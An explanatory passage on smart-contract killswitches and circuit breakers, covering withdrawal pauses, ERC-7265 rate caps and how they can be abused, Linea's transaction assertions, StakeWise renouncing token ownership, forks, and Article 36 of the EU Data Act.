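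Open withdrawals can help a thief even if the flaw is outside the withdrawal code. Suppose the fare contract holds $10 million and a thief uses a bug in the ticketing code to add a false credit of $4 million. Claims on the contract now total $14 million. Stopping withdrawals lets the developers delete the false credit before it is paid out. If withdrawals stay open, whoever withdraws first is paid in full, so a fast thief takes $4 million and the passengers share the remaining $6 million. Paying every claim 71 cents on the dollar would be fairer, but the thief would still get about $2.9 million.

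The contract could instead pay people according to their balances before the theft. StakeWise promised to divide the tokens it recovered from Balancer's thief this way. This works if the developers know when the theft began. It also gives power to whoever chooses the date, since someone who captured the switch could pick a date when his own balance was high.

Blocking withdrawals has drawbacks even when the switch holder is honest. Alston and colleagues warn that a trading halt on a stock market can build up pressure that is released when trading resumes. Depositors who expect a pause to block their withdrawals also have a reason to withdraw at the first rumour.

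### Limiting how fast money can leave

A protocol can cap withdrawals instead of opening or closing them completely. In 2023 Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet proposed ERC-7265, a standard circuit breaker for Ethereum applications. The application passes outgoing tokens through the circuit breaker, which delays or rejects withdrawals above a limit. Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* reports that the two studied ordinary use and found that protocols rarely lose more than 25% of their money suddenly unless somebody is attacking them. QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* explains that the limit is a percentage, so nobody has to update it as the protocol grows.

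Suppose a contract holds $100 million and lets out at most 5% of the remaining balance each day. A thief who takes the whole allowance gets $5 million on the first day, $4.75 million on the second and about $4.51 million on the third, or roughly $14.3 million in total. From a starting balance *B* with a daily cap *c*, the amount taken in *d* days is

*B* × [1 − (1 − *c*)^*d*].

Without the cap, the thief might have taken the full $100 million within minutes. With it, defenders lose at most $5 million if they repair the flaw on the first day, but about half the money if they take two weeks. The cap only slows the theft, so somebody still has to stop it.

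If the cap's daily allowance resets at midnight, a thief who starts at 11:55 p.m. can take two days' worth, or $9.75 million, in ten minutes. Upside's *Circuit Breaker, Pausing, and Liquidity Stress*, the documentation of another protocol, describes an allowance that refills gradually, which avoids this. A 25% limit would rarely disturb honest users, but a thief who knew about it could take almost $25 million without setting it off.

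#### Setting off the limit on purpose

A cap limits legitimate withdrawals as well as thefts, so an attacker can use up the allowance by withdrawing their own money. Suppose the bridge owner deposits $5.3 million in the $100 million contract. The next day's allowance is 5% of $105.3 million, or about $5.27 million. If he withdraws that amount before anyone else does, no passenger can withdraw for the rest of the day. He can then redeposit it and do the same the next day. He never loses the money, so if he borrows it at 10% a year, blocking everyone else's withdrawals costs him about $1,450 a day in interest, plus fees.

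Zellic's security audit finding *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces* reports that anyone with enough capital can set off ERC-7265's circuit breaker and lock up other people's funds until an administrator intervenes. When the administrator lifts the limit, the attacker can withdraw at the same time as everyone else. The administrator also has no way to recover stolen tokens that the breaker has caught. Zellic adds that the breaker counts tokens and ignores their price, so if the price halves, customers withdrawing the same value use up twice as much of the limit.

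Bank acknowledged that a false alarm could in theory amount to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unusable, but he expected adjustable settings to reduce the risk. *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, written by a security reviewer, is harsher, calling circuit breakers a denial-of-service "feature". The reviewer's team had for years reported as a vulnerability anything that could stop a protocol from running. That standard would rule out every switch, including those that have saved money, but "denial-of-service feature" fairly describes what the bridge owner would be getting.

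Upside's limiter makes the attack harder by raising the allowance when new money comes in, so someone who deposits $5.3 million and promptly withdraws it uses up much less of other people's share. The attacker can still deposit early and wait until the money no longer counts as recent. An attacker who spreads a convincing rumour needs no capital, because frightened customers will use up the limit themselves.

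An administrator can lift the cap for honest customers, but that gives a thief a reason to take control of the administrator. The rate limits proposed for smart meters have the same problem. According to The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*, ERC-7265 is designed for upgradable protocols. Somebody can already change the code of such a protocol, and Dumonet argued that the breaker would add new central control only to the most decentralised applications.

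### Rejecting transactions before they take effect

A cap slows a theft that has already begun, but some networks can reject a harmful transaction before it executes. Elem and Talmon describe Phylax's Credible Layer, which works this way. Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, adopted it in January 2026. Each application's developers write assertions, which are rules about states that should never occur. Linea's sequencer, which orders transactions, simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule.

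Euler, the lending protocol that lost $197 million in 2023, has a rule that no single transaction may turn a healthy account into one that others can liquidate. Checks like this can stop an attack that, like Beanstalk's, begins and ends within one transaction, before anyone could trigger a pause.

Elem and Talmon write that the system produces no false positives "by construction", which is true in the sense that the sequencer drops only transactions that break a written rule. But the rule may be wrong, and an honest transaction that nobody foresaw could break it. Alston and colleagues similarly find automatic killswitches in general predictable but too rigid for a changing world. The checks also miss any theft that nobody thought to forbid, and the early adopters had written only one to six assertions each.

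Whether an attacker can turn a rule against honest users depends on what the rule measures. Euler's rule checks what a single transaction does to an account, so a stranger would find it hard to make someone else's ordinary transaction fail. But the bridge owner could jam a rule that limited total daily withdrawals across all users, just as he jammed the cap.

Simulating transactions also takes computing power, so a sequencer that drops transactions without charging for them is exposed to the kind of flooding that made Ethereum's developers abandon their 2016 freeze. However, one operator can block a troublesome sender more easily than many independent miners could.

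The operator of the sequencer controls whether it enforces the rules, so Elem and Talmon class the system as a network-wide power held by a key group. Someone who captured a sequencer could usually leave out transactions even without the checks, so the checks add little danger there. But they give a new switch to whoever can change an application's assertions, since that person could stop the application completely by adding a rule that every transaction breaks.

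### Having no switch

Nobody can change the code of an immutable contract after launch. If the contract also has no pause function, it contains no switch to capture. Other people may still be able to stop what it depends on. Circle can freeze the contract's address if it holds USDC, and validators can halt the chain it runs on. Alston and colleagues add that software with no off switch of its own still needs hardware, which somebody can unplug.

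StakeWise decided to move towards this arrangement after the Balancer theft. Its seven-member emergency multisig had recovered two kinds of token from the thief by temporarily letting the DAO's wallet create and destroy them. crypto.news (2025) reports that StakeWise did not recover about $7 million of osETH, which the thief had quickly converted. DL News reports that this was the first time the multisig had used its emergency powers and that StakeWise thought it should be the last.

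StakeWise's *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* proposed that the DAO give up ownership of both token contracts. The DAO needed that ownership to appoint anyone who could create or destroy tokens in people's wallets. StakeWise thought the power was hard to abuse through an open vote but dangerous when a small group could use it, because an attacker might deceive the group or hack its systems.

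The multisig would stay, but only to stop malicious transactions in the DAO's name. According to StakeWise's documentation, anyone can submit a transaction to the DAO's wallet, and four of the multisig's seven members can reject one that voters have not approved. Someone who gained control of four members could still obstruct the DAO's decisions. But after the change, neither that person nor the DAO could use the token contracts' owner powers to take osETH from holders.

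Besides losing its means of recovery, StakeWise could no longer appoint new controllers for the tokens, which would limit how far it could develop them. Giving up ownership immediately on Gnosis Chain would have prevented the launch of Boost, a planned product, so the proposal delayed the change there until afterward.

DefiLlama records that the vote ran from 5 to 12 December 2025 and that all 5.76 million votes were in favour. StakeWise votes are normally unanimous, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully voters weighed the loss. The vote only authorised the change, which somebody still had to carry out on each chain.

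Whether giving up a killswitch is wise depends on how much an attacker who captured it could take. Suppose a switch would recover $20 million from a theft that has a 10% chance of happening each year, so it saves an average of $2 million a year. If an attacker could use it to take $500 million, giving it up is worthwhile once the yearly chance of capture exceeds 0.4%. If the attacker could take only $50 million, the chance would have to exceed 4%.

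#### Forks as the last resort

People on a blockchain with no killswitch can still agree to change its software through a fork. Nobody holds this power in advance, so an attacker has no particular person to bribe. A fork can also undo a capture, as Steem's users showed when they left for Hive. But organising a fork takes too long to stop a theft in progress.

A fork also depends on companies that issue tokens on the chain. If a chain splits, both resulting chains contain a copy of every USDC token, but Circle has only enough dollars to back one set. The copies on the other chain will therefore be worthless, and Circle's choice of which set to honor may decide which chain people use. Users of a single application have even less freedom to fork, because they can copy an immutable contract and start again, but they can't copy the money locked in the original.

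### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

European law requires some smart contracts to have a killswitch. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act includes "safe termination and interruption" among its essential requirements. It also requires access controls and enough robustness to withstand manipulation by outsiders, so the designer must include a way to stop the contract and protect it from capture. The article does not specify who must hold the switch.

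The rule covers only smart contracts that carry out all or part of an agreement to make data available, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. It binds the vendor of an application that uses smart contracts or, if there is no vendor, a person whose trade, business or profession involves deploying them for others. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, also describes the requirements as applying to data-sharing agreements.

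The ferry companies' fare contract would therefore fall outside Article 36, as would an ordinary exchange or lending protocol. If the companies hired a software firm to deploy a smart contract that sold their passenger figures to a city council, that contract would be covered. An immutable version with no means of stopping it would break the rule. A version whose only pause power had expired, as Balancer's did, would presumably break it too, because nobody could interrupt the contract any longer. An outflow cap would not be enough either, since it slows a contract without stopping it.

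The European Commission proposed removing these requirements in 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The law firm Bird & Bird says the proposal would eliminate Article 36. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* adds that it would instead link compliance to harmonised technical standards. Frankfurt School (2026) supports the deletion and calls the provision impracticable.

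The change was not yet law in late 2026, although part of the wider package was. The EU adopted the part on AI on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the data rules only on 21 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament would begin once Parliament had agreed its own position. Until a repeal takes effect, a vendor who sells an unstoppable contract for data sharing still breaks the existing rule.
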